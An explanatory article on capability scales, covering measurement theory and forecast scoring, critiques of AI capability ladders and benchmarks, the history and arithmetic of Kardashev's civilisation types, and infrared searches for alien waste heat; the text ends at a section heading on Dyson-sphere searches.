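# Kardashev types, AI levels and other capability scales: how they are built and how well they forecast

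## What a capability scale claims

A capability scale is a ranked set of levels that sorts civilisations or AI systems by what they can do or command. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the best-known scale for civilisations in 1964, with three types that differ in how much power a civilisation uses. There are more scales for AI, and most are newer. Companies, research laboratories and international bodies have published them, often as a ladder from simple software to machines that outperform people at nearly everything. People use both kinds to describe the present and, often, to talk about the future.

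Take two labels, "Type II civilisation" and "Level 3 AI". On Kardashev's scale, a Type II civilisation commands about as much power as its star gives off. On the five-level ladder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, Level 3 stands for agents, meaning systems that take actions on a user's behalf. (Other ladders put something else at number 3, so the label means little until one knows whose ladder it comes from.)

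Someone who uses such a label may be making up to four claims. The most modest is that the system belongs in this class and not in the one above. A number also tends to suggest that the step from Level 2 to Level 3 is about as large as the step from Level 3 to Level 4. The third claim is that every system passes through the levels in order, so that no civilisation becomes Type II without having been Type I. The fourth is a forecast with a date, such as "Level 3 by next year". Each claim needs its own evidence, and it is easy to move from the first claim to the fourth without noticing.

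### Ranks and distances

The way a level number is assigned determines what arithmetic can meaningfully be done with it. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science argued for seven years over whether human sensation can be measured, and could not agree on what "measurement" meant. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that any assignment of numerals by rule counts as measurement, and that the useful question is which comparisons the rule supports.

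An ordinal scale gives an order and leaves the distance between levels open. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. The Mohs scale runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and a mineral ranks above another if it scratches it. Garnet scratches quartz, and topaz scratches garnet, so garnet gets a 7. Whether it lies barely above quartz or almost level with topaz, the rank cannot show. *Hard headedness* (2014), a text on measurement, sets the ranks beside readings in Shore units:

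| Mohs rank | Mineral | Instrument reading | Gain over the rank below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Diamond | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| 9 | Corundum | 400 | 200 |
| 8 | Topaz | 200 | 100 |
| 7 | Quartz | 100 | 28 |
| 6 | Orthoclase | 72 | 24 |
| 5 | Apatite | 48 | 27 |
| 4 | Fluorite | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | Calcite | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | Gypsum | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | Talc | 1 | – |

Gypsum is one unit harder than talc by Shore reading, while diamond is 1,100 units harder than corundum. Averages of ranks mislead because they treat these steps as equal. Suppose one box holds a diamond and two pieces of calcite, and another holds apatite, orthoclase and quartz. The second box has the higher average rank (6 against 5.3), but the first has a much higher average Shore reading (506 against 73). The median, or middle item, is harder in the second box on both measures, because the median depends only on order.

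On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. The conversion does not preserve ratios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Saying "twice as much" requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, like kelvins, metres or watts. Stevens held that taking logarithms also requires a ratio scale. This matters for scales of civilisations because the decimal version of Kardashev's types takes the logarithm of a power in watts.

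Some researchers dispute the sharp line between ordinal and interval scales. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, and he saw no good reason to forbid it. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* goes further, arguing that the two-way division is too crude to guide the psychologists, economists and medical researchers who routinely average such data. Some scales may well have steps that are roughly but not exactly equal. Even so, anyone who relies on the distances between steps should give some reason to think they are comparable.

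The steps on a capability scale matter in practice once a rule depends on them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks) can get, with safeguards before each step up. To enforce such an agreement, inspectors would have to know where one step ends and the next begins.

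### Operational criteria

An operational criterion is a rule that lets an outsider measure whether a system has reached a level. The scratch test is a good one because anybody with a piece of quartz can apply it, and two people who do will nearly always agree. But it only ranks minerals, so a clear criterion does not guarantee that the distances between levels are meaningful. To work like the scratch test, the phrase "takes actions on a user's behalf" would need to specify which actions, for how long, with how much supervision, and with what rate of success.

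The physicist Percy Bridgman developed this idea most fully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures in his laboratory nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways of measuring them. In 1927 he concluded that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people measure it. His main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler, the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light, and the distance to the stars through longer chains of inference. Bridgman thought these were strictly different concepts, and that scientists could use one name for them only if the methods gave the same results wherever they overlapped.

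A capability scale can include numbered levels beyond anything anyone has observed, whether or not it has a way to measure them, because language sets no limit on the levels we can describe.

Few people still defend operationalism as a general theory of meaning. If a concept is whatever its test measures, the test can never be wrong, and scientists could not sensibly call one thermometer more accurate than another. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that operationalists could not even define "soluble in water", since a lump of sugar is soluble even while it is dry. One can drop the theory and still require a stated procedure, but then one must also ask whether the procedure measures the right thing.

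### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is named after. A clear scoring rule does not guarantee it. A teacher may mark mathematics by giving a set number of points for each correct answer, but the marks may still depend a good deal on reading speed or on how well pupils know that teacher's favourite questions. The grades may therefore fail to rank pupils by mathematical ability.

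The term comes from psychology, where *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave it its first full account. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. In the example, the scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition reading look weak. No single result settles what the test measures. Confidence comes from finding the correlations that the theory predicts and not finding ones that it doesn't.

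Cronbach and Meehl also explain how a poor measure can become a good one. People first judged by touch which objects were hotter. The mercury thermometer roughly agreed with touch but proved steadier, and physicists later developed a theory of molecular motion that explained why mercury expands. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch. Intelligence tests followed a similar course, starting with teachers' opinions as the standard to match. A scale that starts out vague is therefore not necessarily worthless, but it took both observation and theory to make the thermometer a trusted measure.

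AI capabilities raise the same problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, something that, unlike height, can't be measured directly. If several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together, and the correlations should distinguish that ability from others.

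*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to (construct validity), and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same papers, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1). One of the review's examples is a mathematics contest taken without calculators. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's high score would not predict how well it copes with large ones.

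### Order claims

An order claim is the claim that every system passes through a scale's levels in order. Ranking the levels does not imply that systems do this. For example, the Mohs hardness scale ranks diamond above talc, but diamond does not form from talc.

Sometimes the order of levels holds by definition. In Stevens's classes of scale, every interval scale also meets the requirement for an ordinal scale, because building one requires being able to tell greater from less. Likewise, any civilisation with the power of a star at its disposal has at least the power of a planet. But these definitions do not show that a system spends any time at the lower level before reaching the higher, or that it will not slip back.

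When the levels name different abilities, their order is a factual claim that a single counterexample refutes. If Level 2 means solving hard problems and Level 3 means acting on a user's behalf, a program that books flights reliably but fails at algebra is a counterexample. A defender of the scale can reply that such a program does not really count as Level 3, but that makes the order part of the definition, so the scale no longer predicts which ability will come first.

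### Forecasts that can fail

Waiting can never refute the claim "Humanity will one day be a Type II civilisation", because it has no deadline. A testable forecast needs a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that settle whether the forecast came true. A testable version of "Level 3 AI is coming soon" might be "There is an 80% probability that by 31 December 2028 an AI system will complete, without human help, at least 90 of 100 bookkeeping jobs from a list that a named panel has published beforehand." Any objections to the list should be raised before that date.

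*WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, sets out different checks for different kinds of weather forecast. A forecast of fog either comes true or does not, while a probability of rain needs probabilistic methods. Someone has to compare a worded outlook with the weather by eye, or sort it into categories before checking it.

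The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because he worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by announcing whatever would earn good marks instead of what they expected. In its modern form, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

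The squaring is what makes honesty pay. If an event happens with frequency p, and a forecaster states the probability f every time, the average score comes to

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. Suppose that eight of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event an 80% chance averages 0.16. If she had given each one 100% or 60%, her average would have been worse, at 0.20.

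A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives 80% happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is desirable, but alone it can be nearly useless. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The actual forecasts generally gave rain a higher probability on the wet occasions than on the dry ones, and scored a better 0.19. It also takes many forecasts to judge calibration. When an 80% forecast fails, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky. For an event that happens once, such as the first arrival of some kind of AI, the best one can do is look at her record on other questions.

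Predicting when a level will be reached requires a rate of progress and the assumption that the rate will hold, and a position on a scale supplies neither. A thermometer in a kettle may correctly read 60 °C, but that reading alone doesn't show when the water will boil. If the temperature is rising by ten degrees a minute and continues to do so, the water will boil in four minutes. On an ordinal scale even the rate is doubtful, because the distances between levels are unknown and "one level a year" therefore doesn't describe a steady speed. A scale can still be useful for sorting without justifying a date, much as the Mohs scale separates diamonds from glass without predicting anything.

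### Four questions for every scale

1. Can a system be placed on the scale by measurement? This takes an operational criterion that outsiders can apply, and some evidence that it captures what the level is named after.
2. Do the steps have a meaningful size? Numbering the levels is not enough; there has to be a quantity underneath, or another reason to treat the steps as comparable.
3. Must the levels come in the stated order? If so, it matters whether the order follows from the definitions or from evidence about how systems develop.
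4. Does the scale justify any date? A date needs a measured rate of change, or some other argument about timing, and a forecast that can turn out false.

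## Kardashev's three types and the decimal formula

### A calculation about radio transmitters

The radio astronomer Kardashev introduced his three types in a short paper, *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1964). He wanted to know how powerful a transmitter on another world would have to be for astronomers on Earth to detect it. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) was only a few years old. In *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019), Gindilis and Gurvits trace its modern phase to a 1959 article on radio contact between the stars and to the first search, by Frank Drake in 1960. In the Soviet Union, the astronomer Iosif Shklovsky took up the subject and drew in Kardashev, his former student.

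The main obstacle is distance. A civilisation that doesn't know where its listeners are has to transmit equally in all directions, and a receiver ten times as far away catches a hundredth of the power. Gray, who revised Kardashev's scale in 2020, estimated the power needed to reach listeners with 100-metre dishes. Reaching everyone within 1,000 light years takes about 10¹⁵ watts, roughly fifty times the power humanity now uses for all purposes, and reaching 50,000 light years takes about 10¹⁸ watts. A narrow beam needs far less power. It can cover 1,000 light years with 10⁷ watts if both sides have 300-metre antennas, but the sender has to know where to point it.

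Kardashev sorted the possible senders by how much power they had to draw on:

| Type | Kardashev's description | Power in watts |
|---|---|---|
| I | Technology close to the level of Earth in 1964 | about 4 × 10¹² |
| II | Able to harness the energy its own star radiates | about 4 × 10²⁶ |
| III | In possession of energy on the scale of its own galaxy | about 4 × 10³⁷ |

His example of Type II was a civilisation that had built a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure or swarm that captures most of a star's light. He used the classes to work out which civilisations astronomers might hear. Humanity could not have broadcast large amounts of information across the Galaxy in every direction even if it had used all its energy, but Type II and III civilisations could. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, stresses that the higher types transmit and Type I civilisations like ours listen.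 Kardashev estimated that humanity's publications contained about 10¹⁴ bits, which a channel carrying a billion bits per second could send in about a day.

Near the end of the paper, Kardashev called his estimates "unquestionably of no more than a tentative nature" and left the matter to observation. He did not explain how near to Earth's level a civilisation had to be to count as "close".

### How Type I moved

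Kardashev's Type I described humanity's own level of power use, which he put at 4 × 10¹² watts. Humanity now uses nearly five times as much, so it is Type I by his definition. Most modern accounts place it below Type I because the definition has since changed.

The American astronomer Carl Sagan made the first big change to the scale in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973). He thought the gaps between the types were too wide and proposed decimals. A Type 1.0 civilisation would use 10¹⁶ watts for interstellar communication, a Type 1.1 civilisation 10¹⁷ watts, and so on. His value for Type 1.0 raised the threshold for Type I by a factor of 2,500. Kardashev had used Earth to define Type I nine years earlier, but Sagan rated it "something like Type 0.7".

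Sagan gave no reason for choosing 10¹⁶ watts, but the choice makes the steps between types regular. He described each type as having about ten billion times the power of the one before. In Kardashev's figures, Type II has 100 trillion times the power of Type I, and Type III has 100 billion times the power of Type II.

The idea that a Type I civilisation uses all the sunlight reaching its planet came later still. Gray found no mention of it in the literature before 1994, when Guillermo Lemarchand described Type I as near to contemporary civilisation, with an energy capability equal to the sunlight falling on Earth. These two descriptions conflict, because about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth, some 10,000 times what people use. Lemarchand's examples of decimal types also conflict with the sunlight figure, since they imply Sagan's 10¹⁶ watts for Type I.

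Other writers mixed these versions or added to them. David Lamb's 2001 book on SETI kept Type I's power close to Kardashev's figure but added the ability to restructure planets. A popular 2008 book by the physicist Michio Kaku described Type I civilisations as using all the sunlight that reaches their planet and perhaps controlling earthquakes.

| Writer | What a Type I civilisation is | Power in watts |
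|---|---|---|
| Kardashev, 1964 | Close to Earth's level at the time | 4 × 10¹² |
| Sagan, 1973 | Has a fixed amount of power for interstellar communication | 10¹⁶ |
| Lemarchand, 1994 | Near our level, with power equal to the sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lamb, 2001 | Similar to Earth, but able to restructure planets | 6.6 × 10¹² |
| Kaku, 2008 | Uses all the sunlight striking its planet | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ for Earth |

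The highest of these thresholds is more than 40,000 times the lowest. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why astronomers have found no aliens, defines a Type I civilisation as one that uses all the energy available on a planet. Read literally, that also includes nuclear fuel and the planet's internal heat. Whether humanity has reached Type I therefore depends on which definition an author uses, and readers can't tell that from the label alone.

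### The decimal formula

Sagan's decimals become a formula if Types 2.0 and 3.0 continue the pattern at 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is a civilisation's power in watts and K is its Kardashev index. The logarithm counts powers of ten. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 sets K to 1 at 10¹⁶ watts and makes each whole step in K a ten-billion-fold increase in power. A step of 0.1 is a tenfold increase.

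Many authors credit the formula to Sagan, but his book contains no equation, and he did not spell out the values for Types 2.0 and 3.0. The earliest equation Gray could find was in a Wikipedia article dated 27 November 2004, which cited Sagan's book. *2060* (2022), a study of humanity's progress along the scale, still credits Sagan with proposing the continuous function and with calculating the Type I value from the other two. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) credits the mathematical form to Gray. Gray also found a published version that measures power in units of 10 megawatts instead of the 1 megawatt the equation requires. Using that version places every civilisation 0.1 too low on the scale, as if it had a tenth of its actual power.

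The calculation for humanity is short. The world used 600.3 exajoules of energy in 2025. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, a year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, and a watt is one joule per second. This gives

P = (600.3 × 10¹⁸) / (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ watts

K = (13.28 − 6) / 10 ≈ 0.73

A rating of 0.73 corresponds to 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, which is about 0.2% of the 10¹⁶ watts required for Type I. Humanity would have to multiply its power use by more than 500 to reach Type I, so 0.73 does not mean that it is about three quarters of the way there. The table combines Gray's historical values with the 2025 figure and three hypothetical ones.

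| Case | Power in watts | K | Share of Type I power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 1800 | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.58 | 0.006% |
| Humanity in 1900 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 0.61 | 0.014% |
| Humanity in 1965 | 4.9 × 10¹² | 0.67 | 0.05% |
| Humanity in 2000 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 0.71 | 0.13% |
| Humanity in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 0.19% |
| Hypothetical | 10¹⁵ | 0.90 | 10% |
| Hypothetical | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.97 | 50% |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 100% |

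A civilisation with half the power of Type I scores 0.97, so it must double its power to gain the remaining 0.03 to Type I.

"Three quarters of the way" doesn't work as a measure of powers of ten either, because the index, like Celsius, has an arbitrary zero. K is zero at a million watts only because Sagan put Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts and the types are ten powers of ten apart. If the scale started at one watt and still reached 1 at 10¹⁶ watts, humanity would stand at 0.83. If it started at 10¹² watts, a level humanity passed in the nineteenth century, the figure would be 0.32.

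A given difference in K corresponds to the same proportional increase in power anywhere on the scale. For example, humanity's index rose by 0.15 between 1800 and 2025, which corresponds to a roughly thirtyfold increase in power. In Stevens's terms, K is an interval scale for the logarithm of power. The formula does not establish whether equal steps in K are also equal steps in technological ability.

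Two decimal places also overstate how precisely humanity can be placed on the scale. Redefining Type 1.0 as the total power of sunlight reaching Earth, while keeping the steps the same size, lowers the 2025 value from 0.73 to 0.60. Ćirković (2015), in a review of the scale's first fifty years, calculates 0.72 for humanity in 2012 but lists it as "about 0.8" in a summary table. In the formula, the gap between 0.60 and 0.8 corresponds to a hundredfold difference in power.

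At the upper levels, Kardashev's descriptions do not always match the numbers. A civilisation that captured the Sun's entire output would be Type 2.06, which is close to Type 2. But most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun, and a civilisation that captured all the light of a red dwarf with a thousandth of the Sun's output would score only 1.76, despite harnessing "its own star". Nielsen also points out that Kardashev did not settle whether the energy has to come from the star itself or whether the same number of watts from another source would count. Gray's version resolves both problems by using only the number of watts and treating the planet, star and galaxy as rough illustrations.

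### Extra types, information letters and Barrow's inward scale

Gray added a type at each end of Kardashev's original three. Type 0, at 10⁶ watts (one megawatt), is the biological level. A fully active blue whale reaches almost half a megawatt, and a few thousand people could produce a megawatt with their muscles. Type 4, at 10⁴⁶ watts, represents the observable universe, although one estimate of the universe's total luminosity is a hundred times higher. Sagan had joked that a Type IV civilisation "by definition talks only to itself", which shows how closely he still associated the types with communication.

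Sagan also used letters to rank civilisations by how much information they hold. Type A has 10⁶ bits, and each further letter means ten times as many. He put what we have learned from ancient Greece at Type C and Athens in the age of Pericles at about Type E. For the world of 1973 he estimated 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ bits and combined the two scales into the label 0.7 H. By his own rule, though, H stands for 10¹³ bits, so the letter should have been I or J.

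A bigger problem with the letters is deciding what to count. Gray cites an estimate for 1998 of 10¹⁷ bits in books and other publications, which rises to 10²⁵ bits, a difference of eight letters, once computers are included. Measures of power are also ambiguous, but much less so. Gray nevertheless wrote similar formulas for information, population and the mass of everything people have built. On these, humanity in 2015 scored 1.50, 0.99 and 0.75, compared with 0.72 for power. He offered no theory of how the four are related, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one rank.

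The British astrophysicist John Barrow instead ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. The length scales below come from *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a book on the long-term future of life in the universe.

| Barrow's level | What the civilisation can manipulate | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of its own size | 1 m |
| II-minus | Genes | 10⁻⁷ m |
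| III-minus | Molecules | 10⁻⁹ m |
| IV-minus | Individual atoms | 10⁻¹¹ m |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ m |
| VI-minus | Elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ m |
| Omega-minus | The structure of space and time | 10⁻³⁵ m |

Barrow's scale has the advantage over Kardashev's of giving credit for doing more with less, but it is harder to apply because it sets no threshold for "manipulate". Ćirković puts humanity at about II-minus, with some ambitions towards III-minus in work on graphene and nanotubes. But chemists were making synthetic plastics, and physicists had split the atomic nucleus, decades before anyone engineered a gene. If such feats count, humanity reached parts of III-minus and V-minus before II-minus, so the levels do not come in order. If only full mastery counts, the scale needs a test for mastery, which Barrow's descriptions do not provide.

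According to *The Beginning and the End*, researchers "largely ignored" Barrow's scale. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) aims to combine it with Kardashev's, so that a civilisation's rank reflects both how much energy it harnesses and how small an object it can manipulate.

### From search aid to ladder of progress

The press took up Kardashev's paper within months, and according to Gindilis and Gurvits, the *New York Times* gave a detailed account of it on 29 November 1964. Much of the excitement was about two radio sources, CTA 21 and CTA 102. Kardashev suggested that they might be artificial because both were unusually compact and were brightest near the frequency he thought best for contact. The official English translation mistakenly gives their width as "not less than" 20 seconds of arc, while the Russian original gives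 it as less than 20, which makes them compact.

At a Moscow press conference in April 1965, Soviet astronomers told dozens of reporters that CTA 102 varied in brightness. Kardashev had proposed variability as a sign of an artificial source. Other observatories could not confirm the variation until 1972, and by then the artificial explanation had lost support. CTA 102 is a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy.

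Time's *Space*, an early magazine report on the paper, already has much of the tone of later accounts. It describes Earth as a "crude" Type One civilisation and the higher types as "peaks" for life to reach. A "properly ambitious form of superlife" would go on from its star to capture a whole galaxy. The report puts Type Two at 400,000 billion kilowatts, which it gives as about the output of the Sun, but the Sun's output is a billion times higher.

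Sagan's change was subtler, because he kept the link to communication. But giving Earth a score of 0.7 made reaching Type I seem like an unfinished task. George Basalla, in a 2006 book on scientists and alien intelligence, wrote that Earth had "not quite reached Type I status" because its inhabitants could not capture all the sunlight that reaches it. Kaku went furthest. His Type I civilisations use all of that sunlight, and he adds that they can perhaps tap volcanoes, manipulate the weather and build cities on the ocean. "All planetary power is within their control," he wrote. None of these abilities follows from a number of watts, since a civilisation could command 10¹⁶ watts without knowing how to stop an earthquake.

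More recent explainers usually mention the scale's original purpose. Universe Today describes the 1964 paper as advice on which radio frequencies and energies to look for. *The Kardashev scale*, a Space.com article, reports that the power Kardashev assigned to Type II was also the power a signal would need for astronomers to detect it from anywhere in the universe. It includes a half-serious remark that his comparisons were "a publicity stunt" to help people understand. The scale did attract attention, and Ćirković found in 2015 that more than half of the astronomy publications with the scale in their title or abstract had appeared since the start of the century.

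Nielsen accepts extensions of the idea but objects to attributing them to Kardashev. He is right that the difference matters. The search version concerns what astronomers could detect if such civilisations exist. The ladder version adds the claims that civilisations normally move from one type to the next and that progress consists of doing so.

Kardashev's 1964 paper projected when humanity would reach the higher types if growth stayed steady. In *Strategies of Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Kardashev (1980) thought it "quite probable" that every civilisation passes through our present state, because the same physical laws hold everywhere. That is a thin basis for claiming that civilisations move through the types in order, since the only one we know of is our own. The types are in order by definition, but that doesn't establish whether any civilisation keeps growing.

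In the same article, Kardashev doubted that advanced civilisations would need to spread, asking why they would expand if everything is the same all over the universe. He also defined a civilisation by how it acquires, analyses and uses information. *On the inevitability and the possible structures of supercivilizations* (1985) describes a civilisation's activity by the mass of its constructions, the power it consumes and the information it holds. He evidently did not think that power alone captured how advanced a civilisation was.

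### Efficiency, purpose and detectability

The most common objection to the scale is that it doesn't account for how the power is used. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) notes that a civilisation that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that uses the same power for sophisticated computation. Greater efficiency can even lower a civilisation's rating. If everyone switched to appliances that did the same work on half the electricity, and nothing else changed, humanity's K would fall slightly.

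Critics have proposed other ways to measure civilisations. Csaba Kecskes, who thinks the scale wrongly assumes that bigger is better, proposed a hierarchy based on transport, communications, materials and energy, running from planet dwellers to dwellers in interstellar space. Zoltán Galántai preferred to rank civilisations by the disasters they could survive, from those that a local accident would wipe out to those that nothing could destroy. John Smart has proposed measures of efficiency and density. Robert Bradbury wanted to count the information a civilisation can process, and argued that researchers should abandon or significantly modify Kardashev's classification.

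Ćirković replies that these critics misunderstand the scale's purpose, which is to give astronomers a practical guide to what they could detect. Power is the right thing to rank for that purpose, because a single Type III civilisation would be easier to find than a million civilisations like ours. The three types also match the way matter clumps into planets, stars and galaxies, which are what astronomers observe. He considers Kecskes's scheme too complicated to be widely adopted. Galántai's scheme ranks civilisations by how well they would survive a disaster, which nobody can see from a distance. Civilisations that can survive more also tend to occupy more space and use more resources, so Galántai's ranking depends partly on what Kardashev measured.

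Thermodynamics strengthens this reply. Kardashev pointed out in 1980 that nearly all the energy a civilisation consumes eventually leaves it as radiation. This is true whatever the energy was used for, so two civilisations with the same power give off about the same heat, and a telescope that looks for waste heat should have about the same chance of finding either. Because K measures power and not how it is used, it is a poor measure of advancement but useful in a search.

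Power still doesn't guarantee detection. For radio signals, it sets only an upper limit on what a civilisation could send, since a powerful one may stay silent while a weaker one happens to aim a beam at us. Ćirković himself describes two fictional cases in which the scale would fail. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, people live as software on tiny, extremely efficient hardware. They could perform great feats of engineering but have no wish to, and they leave almost no trace. In the film *Forbidden Planet*, the extinct Krell have left a vast machine with almost unlimited power hidden underground. Ćirković regards such exceptions as too rare and bizarre to matter much. That is a guess, because nobody has observed any civilisation other than ours.

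His defence also gives up the popular reading of the types. If K ranks civilisations by how easily astronomers could detect them, a higher K does not mean that a civilisation is wiser, more capable or further along a common path. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* describes the types as crude because they consider only power, but says "there is no obvious better replacement". Power has the advantage of meaning the same thing for any species, whereas lifespan, for instance, might be a poor measure of a civilisation's medicine because some species may care much less than we do about how long an individual lives.

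## Searches for Type II and Type III civilisations

Kardashev's types began as a guide to radio searches, but astronomers also look for the heat of Type II and Type III civilisations, which is harder to hide than a radio signal. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 looking for the heat of structures built around stars, and many searches have since done so. None has found a confirmed civilisation of either type.

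### From starlight to waste heat

As Kardashev pointed out, nearly all the energy a civilisation takes in eventually leaves it again. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) makes this balance the basis of a search. With every quantity expressed as a fraction of the available starlight, it reads

α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight the civilisation absorbs, ε is the energy it generates in other ways, γ is the heat it radiates, and ν is the energy it disposes of by other means, such as a radio beam. If it uses only starlight and gives off only heat, γ equals α.

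The size of the structure determines how warm it is. A complete shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance would have to radiate 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts from a surface of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, or about 1,360 watts per square metre. A black surface at a temperature of T kelvins radiates 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts per square metre, so the shell would settle at about 394 kelvins (121 °C). The Sun's surface, at about 5,800 kelvins, shines most strongly in visible light, at a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres. The shell would shine most strongly in the mid-infrared, at about 7 micrometres. A shell three times as far out would have nine times the area, a temperature of about 227 kelvins and a peak near 13 micrometres.

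A partial shell makes the star a little dimmer in visible light and much brighter in the mid-infrared. A shell covering 10% of the star dims its visible light by 10%, which is easy to miss because stars naturally differ in brightness. The infrared excess is easier to detect because an ordinary star emits very little at those wavelengths.

Dust, like a Dyson sphere, absorbs starlight and radiates it again as heat. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) note that their equations for a partial Dyson sphere are identical to those for a thin disc of dust around a star. They consider it essentially impossible to prove from brightness measurements alone that a Dyson sphere exists. A detailed spectrum could help, because a Dyson sphere's spectrum should be smooth, without the features that silicate grains produce in the spectrum of dust (*Dyson spheres on H-R diagram*, 2026).

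### Type III: searching whole galaxies

Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a spacefaring species would settle its whole galaxy in much less time than the galaxy's age. If he was right, most galaxies should be either empty or full, and it makes sense to look for Type III civilisations in other galaxies. If not, our galaxy may contain many separate Type II civilisations. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) recommends looking for both. It also describes interstellar travel as much easier than building a Dyson sphere. Humanity's solar panels fall short of enclosing the Sun by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while its most distant probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand.

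The first published search for Type III civilisations was by Annis in 1999. He looked for galaxies that were too dim for how fast their stars move, as they would be if something were absorbing much of their light. According to Griffith and colleagues, his sample was 163 galaxies (57 spirals and 106 ellipticals) and his limit was 75% of the starlight. Because he looked for missing starlight, his result doesn't depend on how a civilisation disposes of its energy.

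Griffith and colleagues searched for waste heat in data from WISE, a NASA satellite that surveyed the whole sky in the infrared. They included the roughly 100,000 galaxies that appeared large enough in its images. To estimate γ, they modelled each galaxy as old stars plus alien waste heat. This method counts heat from natural dust as alien, so each estimate of γ is an upper limit. No galaxy had a γ above 0.85, and only 50 had one above 0.5. Those 50 are probably dusty galaxies that are forming many stars, but the team had not rigorously checked this. If all their heat is natural, the upper limit for the whole sample drops to 0.5.

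The 85% limit assumes that the civilisation runs on starlight. If a galaxy's light is 85 parts heat and 15 parts starlight, and the heat was originally starlight, the civilisation used 85 of the 100 parts the stars produced. If the heat comes from another source, such as fusion reactors, the stars produced only the 15 parts we see, and the civilisation generates 85/15, or about 5.7, times as much. For such sources, the survey therefore rules out only output above about 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight. Neither limit covers a civilisation that releases most of its energy outside the wavelengths WISE observed.

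The survey does not rule out Type III civilisations in these galaxies altogether. Its limits allow for a civilisation that captured a tenth of the power Kardashev specified for Type III, which would still score 3.06 on the decimal formula. A γ of a few per cent would be detectable in elliptical galaxies with little dust, so closer study could tighten the limits there considerably.

A civilisation that absorbed nearly all of its galaxy's starlight might leave the galaxy dark in visible light but bright in the infrared. Griffith and colleagues looked for this combination in 1,732 hydrogen sources from two radio surveys and found no examples.

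### Type II: searching for Dyson spheres

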